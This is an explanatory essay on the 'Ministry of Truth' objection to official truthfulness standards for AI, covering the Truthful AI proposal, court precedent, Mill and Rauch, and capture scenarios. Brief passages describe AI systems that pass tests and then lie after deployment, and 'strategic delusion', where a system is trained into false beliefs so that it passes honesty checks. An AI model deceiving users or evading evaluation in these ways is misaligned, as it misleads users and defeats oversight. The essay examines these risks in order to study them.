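# The "Ministry of Truth" objection to official truthfulness standards for AI

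## Truthfulness standards for AI and the origin of the "Ministry of Truth" comparison

The "Ministry of Truth" objection is an argument against giving any official body the power to decide whether AI systems' statements are true. Those who raise it expect that such a body, whatever its founders intended, will end up deciding which opinions AI may voice. The name comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which the Ministry of Truth forges the historical record. The objection is directed at a proposal in *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), a paper by researchers most of whom were then at the University of Oxford. The paper argues that society should hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness and build institutions to check whether they meet it, and it also raises the objection itself.

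A truthfulness standard is a set of criteria, usually a minimum level, for how far an AI system must avoid stating falsehoods. Evans and colleagues deliberately limit their standard to what the system asserts, and the system may nearly always stay silent or answer "I don't know". They leave out broader qualities, such as not misleading people with true statements, speaking clearly and being open about the limits of its knowledge, because they consider these too vague for a rule that developers can follow and outsiders can check. The standard targets negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this, so not every mistake is a breach. The required level can rise as the technology improves and can differ between fields. For example, a system giving legal information could face a stricter test than one recommending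 television programmes.

One reason for a special rule for machines, despite existing laws against fraud, perjury and defamation, is scale. A chatbot can hold a million separate conversations and choose the statement most likely to persuade each user, whereas a person who writes an article for a million readers shows them all the same words. The chatbot can tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a subject and the truth to those who would notice. Existing laws also tend to depend on an intention to deceive or on proof of harm, and it is unclear what intention a language model has. Machines are also easier to check, because a developer can test one before release and record everything it says, while few people would accept such checks on themselves.

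### One answer, from certification to a ruling

Evans and colleagues describe five roles around an AI system. The developer builds it. The certifier tests it against the standard before deployment. The principal decides where to use the system and may set its goals, and the user talks to it or reads what it writes. The adjudicator rules, after deployment, on whether a challenged statement or system broke the standard. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and some may stay empty. Certifiers and adjudicators are both called evaluators. An evaluator can be a panel of experts, a public agency, a loose group like Wikipedia's editors or another AI system.

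One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB, one band of it. Suppose a software firm built the chatbot and a hat shop uses it. Before the launch, the certifier asks it many thousands of questions, because a system that errs once in a thousand answers will look faultless in a short test. The certifier estimates how often the chatbot states negligent falsehoods and tries to provoke the worst ones it can. If the chatbot passes, the certifier must still make sure that the shop runs the version that was tested.

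A customer then asks the chatbot about sun protection, believes the answer and buys the hat. She later finds laboratory figures that contradict the claim, and complains. The adjudicator needs the record of the conversation, because the same sentence can make different claims in different contexts, and must decide what a listener would have taken the chatbot to mean. It then hears evidence from the shop and the software firm, establishes what the hat blocks, and considers whether a comparable AI system would have avoided the claim.

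If the ruling goes against the chatbot, Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible for building a system with too little regard for truth, and the principal for telling it to exaggerate or for withholding the laboratory figures from it. If the hat's manufacturer had deceived everyone with a credible label, the falsehood would not be negligent and nobody would owe a penalty for the chatbot's answer.

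The complaint stage exists because certification can miss problems. Testers may not talk to a system as customers do, and a developer could build one that behaves well in testing and lies afterwards, much as Volkswagen built diesel cars that passed emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road. An adjudicator works from real conversations. The complaint about a hat is easy to resolve because a laboratory can settle it. But the same office could receive a complaint about what a chatbot had said on minimum wages and unemployment, where economists who make no obvious errors reach opposite conclusions. Objectors worry about complaints of this kind.

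### Truthfulness and honesty

An evaluator might avoid some of this trouble by asking only whether an AI system says what it believes. Evans and colleagues call that property honesty and keep it apart from truthfulness, which is a match between what the system says and the world. They illustrate the difference with a system that reports either "It's a bird" or "It's a plane". Say that the object is a plane. A system that takes it for a bird and reports a bird is honest but not truthful. One that takes it for a bird and reports a plane has stated a truth dishonestly. The paper gives the definitions in logical form, with a third property to complete the set:

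- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every statement S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

Honesty and freedom from delusion together yield truthfulness, since a system that says only what it believes, and believes only what is true, says only what is true. Honesty without the third property guarantees nothing about the world. (A machine with no beliefs that never speaks passes all three tests, so the definitions are of use only for systems that also have a job to do.)

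Evans and colleagues had two main reasons for choosing truthfulness. The first is that beliefs are hard to inspect. It is not obvious what it means for a language model to believe something, and a developer who wanted a lying system could build one that nobody can interpret. The second is what they call strategic delusion. If training rewards the hat chatbot for sales and punishes it for saying anything it does not believe, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe that the hats block all ultraviolet light. It will then pass honesty checks while misleading customers. A developer could cause this deliberately, perhaps even switching the false belief on only during sales conversations.

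Evans and colleagues also see a difficulty with systems that have many parts. A company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know is false, and we might then say that the company lied, though she did not. A network of AI components could likewise produce falsehoods without any part contradicting its own beliefs. Evans and colleagues still want certification to include honesty tests, but their best guess is that requiring honesty alone would allow too many falsehoods.

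Choosing truthfulness over honesty as the standard invites the Ministry of Truth objection. To test honesty, an evaluator compares a statement with the AI system's internal states. To test truthfulness, it must compare the statement with the world, which requires its own view of what is true. If its judgments also bind other people, the evaluator becomes an arbiter of truth. Evans and colleagues concede that nobody has full knowledge of what is true and that any mechanism for judging it would make errors.

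### Voluntary certificates and official standards

Evans and colleagues sketch a voluntary arrangement that doesn't require a government. Some body awards certificates of truthfulness, and developers apply for them because customers want certified systems. The same body could hear complaints and withdraw a certificate from a chatbot that keeps stating falsehoods. A developer who distrusts the body can do without the certificate, and a user who prefers an uncertified chatbot can keep using it.

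A mandatory standard applies by default to every system in some domain. The domain may be private, such as a company's app store that admits only certified chatbots, or it may be an industry or a whole country, with licensed exceptions for people such as researchers who study untruthful systems. Evans and colleagues expect broader domains to bring greater benefits, because users could trust any system there without looking for a certificate. They also expect broader domains to carry a greater risk of harmful overregulation.

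An official standard is something slightly different: a truthfulness standard that a state sets, enforces or makes a condition of doing business with it. An app store's rule can be mandatory without being official. A government purchasing rule is official even though it binds only the companies that want the contract, and it may affect what everyone else gets if those companies do not care to maintain two versions of a product. A standard also remains official if the state sets it and licenses private firms to do the enforcing, an option that Evans and colleagues discuss. The comparison with Orwell has most force against official standards, because a developer can walk away from a private certifier and cannot walk away from the law. (A dominant app store would be hard to walk away from too.)

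### What Orwell's Ministry does

In Orwell's novel, the one-party state of Oceania divides its government among four ministries. The Ministry of Truth is responsible for news, entertainment, education and the fine arts. Winston Smith, the main character, works in its Records Department, and History Hit's *1984 by George Orwell* reprints the chapter that describes his job. He receives slips of paper with the dates of old issues of *The Times* that no longer suit the Party. In one issue, the government had promised not to cut the chocolate ration during 1984. The ration is about to go down from thirty grammes to twenty, so Smith replaces the promise with a warning of a probable cut. The department then reprints the whole issue, files it under its original date and destroys the old copy. On the same day he invents a dead war hero, Comrade Ogilvy, to replace an official who has fallen from favour.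 His written instructions refer to errors and misprints that need putting right "in the interests of accuracy" and never mention forgery.

A regulator of AI truthfulness would share some of these features. It would be an official body, its verdicts would determine which version of a fact a chatbot may repeat without penalty, and it would describe its work as correcting errors. If the government of the day chose its staff, the regulator might favor that government.

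Other features of the Ministry have no counterpart in a regulator of AI truthfulness. The Ministry's primary job is to write the news, textbooks and novels, whereas a regulator would rule on statements made by other people's systems. The Ministry also burns the originals of the records it alters, so that nobody can prove the falsification. A ruling against a chatbot would leave newspapers and archives unchanged, and people could still say what the chatbot may not.

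The Ministry also differs in purpose from the evaluators that Evans and colleagues propose. It is indifferent to the truth. At one point Smith lowers a forecast of boot production from 145 million pairs to 57 million, so that the announced output of 62 million will look like a triumph. He thinks it very likely that no boots were made at all, and that nobody knows or much cares. An evaluator would be trying to find the truth, and could fail by getting it wrong or by giving way to pressure. The comparison is therefore a poor description of the proposal. To work as a warning about what an arbiter of truth could turn into, it needs an argument about how the change would happen.

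### The phrase in *United States v. Alvarez*

American judges have also used the comparison, in a case about a lie told by a person. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, at his first public meeting as a board member of a California water district, introduced himself as a retired marine who held the Congressional Medal of Honor. This was a lie, and the Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a federal crime punishable by up to a year in prison, even if he gained nothing by it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found that the Act violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

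Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that the Act would endorse a government power, with no clear limit, to list subjects on which false statements are punishable. In FindLaw's text of the opinion, the famous line comes next: "Our constitutional tradition stands against the idea that we need Oceania's Ministry of Truth." Nobody in the case doubted that Alvarez had lied, so Kennedy's objection did not depend on the government getting its facts wrong.

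The sentence is famous, but it carries limited legal weight because only three other justices joined Kennedy's opinion, making it a plurality rather than a majority. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed that the Act was unconstitutional but thought Congress might write a narrower one, such as a law limited to lies that cause specific harm. Kennedy himself immediately added that the government may restrict false claims made to commit fraud or obtain money. A hat seller's claim about ultraviolet light is much closer to that exception than to Alvarez's boast. But Kennedy also noted that even in some fraud and defamation cases, a false statement is not enough, and the speaker must have known it was false or been reckless about whether it was true. Negligence, the test that Evans and colleagues propose for machines, is easier to prove.

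Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, saw no danger to valuable speech in a law that punished only verifiable falsehoods. He pointed out that Alvarez's own lawyer had conceded that there was no truthful speech the Act might deter. The dispute over AI raises much the same question of whether a rule that starts with plain falsehoods can stay limited to them.

In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a central institution with power over the standards for true speech "has shades of authoritarianism", and gave Orwell's Ministry of Truth as the example. In 2022, the phrase became the standard insult in American politics for the Department of Homeland Security's short-lived Disinformation Governance Board.

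People who fully accept the comparison want no arbiter. They would leave companies, users and rival AI systems to dispute what is true, with nobody's verdict binding on the rest. Evans and colleagues defend a narrow and accountable standard, under which evaluators penalise plain falsehoods, show their evidence and can reverse their own rulings. Others would create no new truth body and rely on rules that governments enforce through existing powers, such as the terms of public contracts, the licensing of online services or, in one recent American proposal, the Federal Trade Commission's authority over deceptive business practices.

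## The objection: whoever judges what AI may say will come to judge opinion

People who want no arbiter rarely set out their reasoning step by step. Most of it fits into four premises:

1. Disputed questions will reach the evaluator. People will complain about what chatbots say on wages, vaccines and elections, as well as about hats.
2. No neutral procedure settles those questions, so the evaluator can rule on them only by taking a side.
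3. Powerful people gain from controlling the verdicts, so they will try to control them, and some will succeed.
4. Each verdict binds many AI systems at once and is hard to undo.

Objectors conclude from these premises that the evaluator will end up judging opinion, and that the effects will spread further and last longer than those of ordinary censorship.

An adjudicator doesn't choose what people complain about, and people complain most about subjects they care about. In *All of Owain_Evans's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Evans expects many of the questions people ask AI to have little to do with political controversy, and gives most of natural science as an example. He is probably right, but the complaints are likely to be more political than the questions. A regulator could receive thousands of letters about one answer on an election result and none from a million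 people who asked a chatbot about boiling points.

Some subjects have decisive tests. A computer program runs or crashes, and a forecast about next month comes true or doesn't. No such test will reveal why one group of people earns more than another. An evaluator could follow the majority of experts, but it would have to choose whose expertise counts, and economists and sociologists may disagree. It could also leave disputed questions alone, or allow any answer that expresses uncertainty, as Evans and his co-authors suggest. But people dispute even the shape of the earth, so someone must decide which disputes to take seriously. Partisans who think their opponents argue in bad faith will not accept that a question is open, and they will see the evaluator's refusal to judge it as a decision against them.

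Evans and colleagues warn in their abstract that political interests could capture the evaluation mechanisms, leading to harmful censorship and propaganda. A government could use them to protect its record on unemployment, and a large AI developer might favor a standard that its smaller rivals fail. One reader who commented on the paper's online summary went further, arguing that biased groups have already captured almost every body that evaluates claims, to varying degrees, and that more influential bodies are more likely to be captured. If so, anyone designing a standard has a problem, because the wide coverage, public trust and serious penalties that make a standard useful also make it worth capturing.

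The fourth premise is that a verdict on AI speech could apply widely and be hard to reverse. A libel judgment against one newspaper binds only that newspaper, but a verdict that some claim is a negligent falsehood could affect every AI system under the standard, and developers would train their next systems to avoid the claim. Reversing the verdict could then become harder, because the systems people use to look for evidence would omit the rejected claim or mention it only as a mistake. Evans and colleagues think early standards might be particularly important because of the precedents they set. They also describe ossification, in which new evidence gradually stops changing past verdicts, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

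Objectors put their weight on different premises, and they disagree about what exactly would go wrong.

### Mill, Rauch and the leeches

Some objectors think it is wrong to issue even one binding verdict on an opinion, however honest the judges are. The classic source is chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), where the English philosopher John Stuart Mill writes, "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." He argues that authorities who suppress an opinion they believe is false may be mistaken, as authorities often have been, and that by refusing to let others hear the case for it, they treat their own certainty as absolute. If the opinion is partly true, the public loses that part. Even if it is wholly false, people who never hear the truth challenged come to hold the truth as a prejudice, with little idea of the grounds for it.

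Mill considers the reply that governments act on fallible judgment whenever they raise a tax or go to war, and nobody thinks they should stop. He answers that we may presume an opinion true when it has survived every chance to refute it, but that we may not forbid people to refute it on the presumption that it is true. In his view, we are entitled to act on our opinions because other people are free to contradict them. On this reasoning, an evaluator that punishes AI systems for contradicting its view weakens its own grounds for confidence in that view.

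Mill was writing about people, but much of his case concerns what an audience loses when it cannot hear an opinion. That loss depends on whether the audience can hear the opinion elsewhere, not on whether a person or a machine would have voiced it. Mill also limits his argument. He says that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, and in chapter 5 he accepts in principle that public authorities may control trade to prevent fraud by adulteration. A ruling on what a hat blocks resembles that kind of control, unlike a ruling on whether minimum wages cause unemployment.

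Jonathan Rauch, an American journalist, turned a similar idea into two rules in *Kindly Inquisitors* (1993). The first is that no one gets the final say, so a statement counts as knowledge only if people can still try to debunk it and only as long as it survives their attempts. The second is that no one has personal authority, so a check counts only if it gives the same result whoever does it. A laboratory measurement of a hat satisfies both rules. A verdict that counts because a particular office issued it breaks the second rule, and if nobody may challenge it afterwards, it also breaks the first. Rauch accepts that institutions such as scientific journals may reject claims. An author rejected by one journal can submit the paper to another or publish it independently. His rules therefore count against a binding official verdict much more than against a voluntary certificate.

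A reader of the online summary of *Truthful AI* argued that the paper's techniques could make AI systems say only what our society defines as true. A sixteenth-century society using the same techniques would have produced an AI that told people to cure fevers with leeches. On this view, the standard regulates agreement with the majority rather than truth. It works well for mathematics and basic observations but begins to fail on anything even slightly controversial.

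The example does not depend on corrupt officials, because the physicians on a sixteenth-century panel would have sincerely believed in leeches. But an AI system built in that century and trained on its books would probably have recommended leeches even without a standard. The standard does harm only when a system would otherwise have correctly contradicted the panel. That may have seemed unlikely in 2021, when language models knew less than careful people did, but it becomes more likely as the systems improve. Evans and colleagues say that judging a very advanced AI's statements might be like a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. A panel in that position could penalise a true statement because none of its members could follow the evidence.

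### From friendly appointments to settled precedent

Other objectors would accept an honest evaluator but doubt that it would stay honest. Evans and colleagues, who support the proposal, give the clearest account of how it might change. They describe a series of steps, each presented only as possible, that begins with appointments and ends with AI systems helping to keep a bias in place.

In the minimum wage example, suppose a government that has just raised the minimum wage appoints several evaluators who share its views. It can choose honest, competent economists, because many already agree with it. Someone then complains that a chatbot told a shopkeeper the increase would lead to job losses. The evaluators read the evidence as they always have and find that the chatbot stated a negligent falsehood. They dismiss a complaint about another chatbot that promised no jobs would be lost.

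The two rulings then become precedents. The next panel may contain people with other views, but it has reasons to follow earlier decisions, since developers have trained their systems to comply with them and an evaluator that reversed its rulings after every election would look political. A bias that began with one set of appointments can therefore outlast the people who held it.

In the last step, the evaluator uses AI systems that it earlier judged truthful to help with its evaluations. No human panel could read more than a small fraction of what chatbots say, and Evans and colleagues count automated evaluation among the things that could make high standards practical for AI. But a system earned its good record partly by agreeing with the skewed rulings. When the evaluator later asks it whether minimum wages reduce employment, its answer will look like independent support for the precedent,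 even though the precedent helped to select the system. Someone who challenges the ruling now faces a former panel, a body of case law and a set of certified AI systems, which all agree because of the same few appointments.

Everyone in this sequence after the first appointments could be acting in good faith, and nobody forges anything, as the clerks in Orwell's Records Department do. That makes the sequence more plausible than a conspiracy and harder to notice. A law that divided the appointments between parties could interrupt it, as could an appeal body that refused to treat the early rulings as binding. The objector argues that a government with a reason to capture the evaluator also has a reason to remove those obstacles.

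### Why a certified party line could be worse than no standard

Another comment on the online summary compares a captured standard with no standard. If nobody intervenes, the commenter suggested, developers may train most AI systems to say whatever wins clicks and attention. People will quickly learn that these systems talk a great deal of nonsense, and only fools will trust them. In the commenter's second scenario, politicians and company heads read *Truthful AI*, like it, and build "prestigious Ministries of Truth" that train AI systems to be truthful, which in practice means following the party line. More people will believe these systems because they will say all the right things and carry the right certificates.

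The writer also argued that the party line will sometimes be obviously false, and that a capable system under pressure to repeat it will either learn to say what it doesn't believe or come to believe it. In the terms of *Truthful AI*, the standard would produce a dishonest system or a deluded one, the faults its designers wanted to prevent. The writer expected deception to develop in unregulated systems too, but thought the Ministries would bring it on faster. Another participant in the discussion feared that the damage would spread beyond politics, since a system trained on biased verdicts might no longer be trying to tell the truth about anything.

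Suppose an uncertified chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and its users believe 30% of what it tells them. They end up with six false beliefs. If a certified chatbot gets only 10 wrong but its users believe 80% of what it tells them, they end up with eight. The standard has halved the number of false answers, but users hold more false beliefs than before.

Those same users also gain 72 true beliefs from the certified chatbot, compared with 24 from the other. Evans and colleagues regard this gain as one of the main benefits of a standard, because people who cannot tell truth from falsehood can protect themselves only by disbelieving both. So a count of false beliefs doesn't show that the standard is worse. The objector also has to argue that a party line produces a worse kind of error. An uncertified chatbot's mistakes may favor different sides, and its rivals make different mistakes. A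 captured evaluator would give everyone the same eight false beliefs, and those beliefs would help whoever had captured it.

In the *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021), an online question-and-answer session with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Owain Evans and their co-authors, a participant asked about this danger. One author called it a real and harmful possibility but was sceptical of any argument that a problem should go unsolved because the solution would make people complacent. The burden of proof, in this author's view, lies with those who would leave the problem alone. Another doubted that people would distrust uncertified systems in the first place:

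- Systems that constantly state wild falsehoods are not very useful, so developers have reason to make them fairly reliable on uncontroversial subjects.
- Some readers will trust a text because it is witty, easy to read or sounds expert.
- People will not always know whether a machine wrote what they are reading.
- Human charlatans already have devoted followers, and AI charlatans could experiment far more to find out what works.

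The questioner agreed with all four points and ended by "basically" endorsing the project. A narrower question remained, because the authors expected some regulation of AI falsehoods whatever they wrote. The questioner thought that rules inspired by the paper might well be better than the rules that would come anyway, but mostly expected them to be much the same. That is a large retreat from the claim that a standard is worse than none. Experience since 2021 also counts against the prediction of general distrust, since very large numbers of people now use chatbots that no truthfulness body has certified. (Using a chatbot is not the same as believing it, of course.)

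Certification could lead people to trust AI too much even if the evaluator never enforced an official opinion. Another critic of the paper pointed out that a ban on negligent falsehoods leaves an AI system many other ways to mislead, such as telling a suggestive story or playing on the user's feelings. If developers still reward the system for persuading people, it will use those methods more, and the certificate will have made its users less wary. The critic compared this to training a strong chess program never to give checkmate with its queen, since an ordinary player would lose just as often in other ways. The critic also thought excessive trust more dangerous than excessive distrust, because companies and societies that distrust useful machines lose money and have a reason to change, while misplaced trust may last. This is a serious criticism of a narrow standard, but it implies that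 the evaluator should look at more than false statements. That would give the evaluator more discretion, which the Ministry of Truth objection warns against.

### Competition instead of an arbiter

Some opponents of official standards would rely on the free market instead. In *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry*, Casey Mattox and Nick Krosse urge policymakers not to overregulate AI "in the name of truth". Mattox is a constitutional attorney and vice president for legal strategy at Stand Together, a philanthropic network founded by the businessman Charles Koch. Krosse works on technology and speech policy at Stand Together Trust. Their essay appeared in *The Ripon Forum*, the magazine of the Ripon Society, a Republican public policy organisation. They do not mention *Truthful AI*, but object to governments telling AI systems what to say, with China as their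 main example.

Mattox and Krosse hold that people discover truth through open debate and that nobody can program it into a machine. They argue that a state that decides which speech to permit politicises the truth and makes people afraid to speak. They would rely on competition between AI models, spurred by public rankings. As a precedent they cite the college free-speech rankings of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group. The top score rose from 64% in 2020 to nearly 80% in 2026, and university leaders often ask the group how to improve their positions. Mattox and Krosse see the beginning of a similar scorecard for AI in a report by The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University. The centre examined eight leading models and found that those from more open societies were generally better at "truth-seeking".

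Mattox and Krosse accept evaluators, since a ranking is also a verdict. Like Rauch, they object to verdicts that are binding. But their evidence that competition could replace such verdicts is weak. The college scores measure how well universities protect speech, as judged by the group that ranks them, and a rise in the top score is little evidence that other universities improved. Even a general rise would not show that competition makes statements more accurate. A chatbot can score well on openness by refusing fewer questions and still answer many of them wrongly. Their essay opens with chatbots that advised people to eat rocks and recommended books that did not exist. Competition may well remove blunders like these, because customers notice them and complain.

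Customers are less likely to complain about a false statement they already believe. In the *AMA on Truthful AI*, one author expected developers to feel pressure to keep their systems close to the intended audience's beliefs on controversial subjects. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, predicted in a reply to Evans that individual choice would be enough, without any government action, to divide people between separate sets of AI systems, one for each major ideology. Most people do not fully agree with any major ideology, so they would have to put up with some propaganda and censorship whichever set they chose.

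### What would turn "may" into "will"

The four premises do not prove that every evaluator will police opinion. Powerful people may try to capture evaluators and succeed only some of the time. The objector needs a further premise to show that evaluators will police opinion, not just that they may, and each version of the argument needs a different one.

Followers of Mill and Rauch have the least to prove, because they make no forecast about politicians. They must show that an evaluator cannot avoid ruling on opinions, either directly or by deciding which questions are open. A method of separating plain falsehoods from opinions would refute them if people with opposing politics could apply it and get the same results. Showing that an official ruling can bind AI systems while leaving everyone free to contest it would also refute them, because nobody would then have the final say. If no such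 method exists, they have established only that the evaluator will sometimes judge opinion, not that it will do so often or for anyone's benefit.

If the institutional argument has four steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, all four will happen about 24% of the time, which is too low to justify saying that the evaluator "will" come to judge opinion. But the risk recurs with every round of appointments. Suppose that each round carries a 5% chance of capture. If capture is permanent, the chance that it has happened by the twentieth round is about 64%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If a captured evaluator instead has a 45% chance of recovering in each round, it will spend only about a tenth of its time under capture in the long run (5 divided by the sum of 5 and 45). These figures are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on its fourth premise.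 Over many rounds, even a small risk makes capture almost certain to last if nobody can reverse it, while a moderate chance of recovery means that the evaluator is captured only a small part of the time.

These objectors therefore have to show that skewed verdicts would resist correction, and their best reason for thinking so is the feedback from certified AI systems. Researchers might be able to refute them by studying courts, statistical offices and drug regulators, which have ruled on contested facts under many governments, to see how often politicians bent their findings and how long the damage lasted. Evans adds that political capture comes in degrees, and proposes asking what percentage of a mechanism's answers are wrong because of bias. Objectors who accept that test must say what percentage would make an evaluator a Ministry of Truth. If they reject it and count any biased ruling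 as capture, their prediction is too easy to fulfil to tell us much.

An objector who claims that a standard would be worse than none must show that the extra trust people place in certified falsehoods would do more harm than the standard would do good by reducing falsehoods and leading people to believe more truths. Experiments could test part of this, for example by showing people the same false answers with and without a certificate and counting how many they believe. The argument would fail if the certificate made little difference on political subjects, or if people believed uncertified chatbots almost as readily.

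Someone can oppose official standards without being certain that those who enforce them will come to judge opinion. They could think a one-in-ten chance of a lasting party line in every chatbot is reason enough to refuse. But the argument then becomes a comparison of risks, and opponents must also count the harm from falsehoods that nobody would penalise without the standards.

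## The authors' reply on scope: penalise plain falsehoods and allow qualified opinion

One of Evans and colleagues' main defences against censorship is to give the evaluator as little as possible to judge. Under their proposed rule, an AI system may decline to answer, and it may say almost anything if it indicates how uncertain or unusual the claim is. It risks a serious penalty only if it presents a plain falsehood as settled fact. If the rule works as intended, a chatbot can still voice an unpopular opinion, and the evaluator will judge only whether it overstated its certainty.

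### What the rule would penalise

The risk of falsehood that the standard tolerates depends partly on how confidently the system speaks. Evans and colleagues say that a statement that is more likely true than not could still break the standard if the system made it sound much more certain than that.

They want the standard to concentrate on severe falsehoods, which anyone well informed about the situation would judge to be obviously far from the truth. They consider the case for punishing these more robust than the case for punishing small inaccuracies, and they suspect that penalties should rise sharply with severity. They also think developers can build systems that reliably avoid severe falsehoods, because a system that can't answer every question only has to detect when its answer would be unreliable. It can then refuse to answer or express doubt, which makes any mistake much less severe.

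Evans and colleagues argue that even a standard that rules out only severe falsehoods can help users detect subtler deception, such as the half-truths a good salesman uses to mislead people without lying outright, because users can ask questions. A customer who suspects the hat chatbot of half-truths can ask whether a knowledgeable third party would call the conversation misleading. The chatbot can admit that it would, refuse to answer, which would look suspicious, or tell a plain lie that the evaluator can punish. Evans and colleagues call this technique truthfulness amplification. It works only if people think to ask, and Evans has conceded elsewhere that some will not.

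The freedom to stay silent also limits what an official could do with the standard. A government could not use it to make every chatbot praise its record on unemployment, because a chatbot that declines to discuss unemployment has stated no falsehood. But if a confident claim risks a penalty and silence does not, a cautious developer may train its chatbot to avoid the subject. An opinion could then disappear from AI systems without anyone banning it. Customers who find such a chatbot useless may press the developer to have it answer, though probably less on subjects that few of them ask about.

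The allowance for caveats matters most to the dispute. Evans and colleagues would have evaluators treat questions differently according to how hard they are to settle. An unbiased outsider can check some statements easily. Others, such as a forecast of the weather on a particular day next year, call for a probability, which evaluators can compare with the usual weather in that area. For the effects of minimum wages, it is unclear how to arrive at even a probability. On such questions, the authors suggest that evaluators treat overconfident statements as negligent and allow all sufficiently unconfident ones.

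Their example of an overconfident statement is "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment." In the acceptable version, the AI system says that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment substantially in most places that have them, and adds that many people interpret the evidence differently. Both versions lean the same way, so the user still hears the opinion when it is qualified.

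A claim that states a probability can still be confident. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that announces that it has considered all the relevant evidence and that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. This claim allows for doubt about God's existence but not about the system's own judgment. An unconfident claim discourages listeners from relying on it too much and encourages them to check other sources.

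The allowance extends to questions that almost everyone considers settled, because evaluators can be wrong about those too. An AI system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that most people disagree, including almost every scientist. This answers the leeches example well, because a sixteenth-century AI system that doubted the treatment could have told patients so if it admitted that the physicians disagreed. The allowance also meets part of Mill's complaint, since the audience can still hear the rejected opinion and the reasons for it.

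Evans and colleagues consider it a warning sign if a standard stops AI systems from expressing certain opinions "no matter what caveats they attach". They would even let a system say that the adjudicator would probably consider its next statement false, and then make the statement so that people could reassess it. Outsiders could check for the warning sign without settling any question of economics, by submitting heavily qualified versions of opposing opinions and seeing whether the evaluator penalises any of them.

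A biased evaluator could still pass that check. It might let chatbots state one side of the minimum wage debate as plain fact but require them to hedge every sentence on the other side. It would ban neither opinion, but users would take one as established fact and the other as a doubtful minority view. To detect this, outsiders would have to submit equally confident claims from both sides and compare the verdicts.

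Keeping the evaluator away from controversy also reduces what a standard can achieve. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that some benefits, such as countering propaganda and informing voters, arise most clearly when AI systems discuss controversial subjects. They think many other benefits would remain. AI can help search for a cancer cure without deciding whether any religion is true. Even on minimum wages, a system could report every survey of economists and summarise the arguments, as a knowledgeable journalist would. But it could select the evidence unfairly, and the user would again have to ask the right questions to find out.

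### The negligence test

Evans and colleagues describe a way of deciding with numerical scores whether a statement is a negligent falsehood:

1. **Interpret the statement.** The evaluators separate a long answer into individual claims and judge each in context. If a claim is ambiguous, they weight each reading by how likely a listener is to understand it that way. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true of height and false of volume. If nine listeners in ten would think of height, the statement might score 0.9.
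2. **Score its accuracy.** The evaluators give the claim a number from 0 to 1. For a clear proposition this can be the probability that it is true. For a vague one, such as a promise that something will happen around 2pm, it is a looser measure of accuracy. The evaluators should use everything known about the subject, including facts that emerged after the system spoke.
3. **Get a second score from a benchmark AI.** This is a group of AI systems that the evaluators train to approximate their own accuracy scores. The group should use a wide variety of methods, and the evaluators limit its computing resources so that it makes a fair comparison.
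4. **Compare both scores with a threshold.** The statement is a negligent falsehood only if both scores fall below it. If the evaluators' score is low and the benchmark's is not, the statement was probably false, but AI systems of the time could not be expected to recognise this.

The evaluators use a benchmark because judging the accused system by what it was capable of knowing would let an unscrupulous company escape penalties by deploying a system that seemed weak. There is also an exception for probabilities. If the evaluators put the chance of rain at 30%, the benchmark gives 60% and a chatbot gives 45%, the chatbot's forecast is not negligent because it is closer than the benchmark's to the evaluators' estimate.

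The following table applies the test to three statements. All the scores are invented.

| Statement | Evaluators' score | Benchmark AI's score | Threshold of 0.2 | Threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat. | 0.01 | 0.02 | Violation | Violation |
| A high minimum wage does not reduce employment. | 0.45 | 0.48 | No violation | Violation |
| Minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, but many people disagree. | 0.85 | 0.80 | No violation | No violation |

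With the threshold at 0.2, the evaluator penalises only the severe falsehoods that the authors most want to prevent, so both statements on minimum wages pass. At 0.7, it also penalises the confident statement, as their example requires, but the qualified one still passes.

If accuracy simply means the probability of being true, the choice of threshold can also favour one side of an unsettled question. The opposite claim, that a high minimum wage does reduce employment, would then score 0.55 from the evaluators and 0.52 from the benchmark. Both confident claims pass at a threshold of 0.2 and fail at 0.7. At 0.5, however, the evaluator would penalise the claim that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment and pass the claim that it does, because of a difference of a few points. Evans and colleagues mention gradually raising the threshold to tighten the standard. Raising it from 0.2 to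 0.7 would pass through the range in which only one of the two claims is penalised.

An evaluator could avoid this by marking down unjustified confidence, so that both plain statements about minimum wages scored low. That is probably closer to what the authors intend, since they want evaluators to consider how much confidence a system expresses. But the score would then depend on how strong the evaluator thinks the evidence is, and people who disagree about minimum wages often disagree about that too.

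### Giving more weight to the worst falsehoods

A certifier has to judge a whole system as well as single statements, and could do so by averaging the accuracy of everything the system says in testing. Evans and colleagues point out that many half-truths could then easily outweigh a clear lie. Among the possible corrections, they suggest calculating how negligently false each claim is as

(1 − accuracy)^a

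A clearly stated truth scores 0 and an obvious falsehood scores 1. The evaluators choose the number a, and a higher value puts more weight on exceptionally false statements.

If a is 1, the evaluators' scores from the table give 0.99 for the flat-Earth claim, 0.55 for the confident minimum wage claim and 0.15 for its caveated form. If a is 3, they give about 0.97, 0.17 and 0.003. Raising a from 1 to 3 therefore makes the flat-Earth claim count as almost six times as bad as the confident minimum wage claim, up from less than twice as bad.

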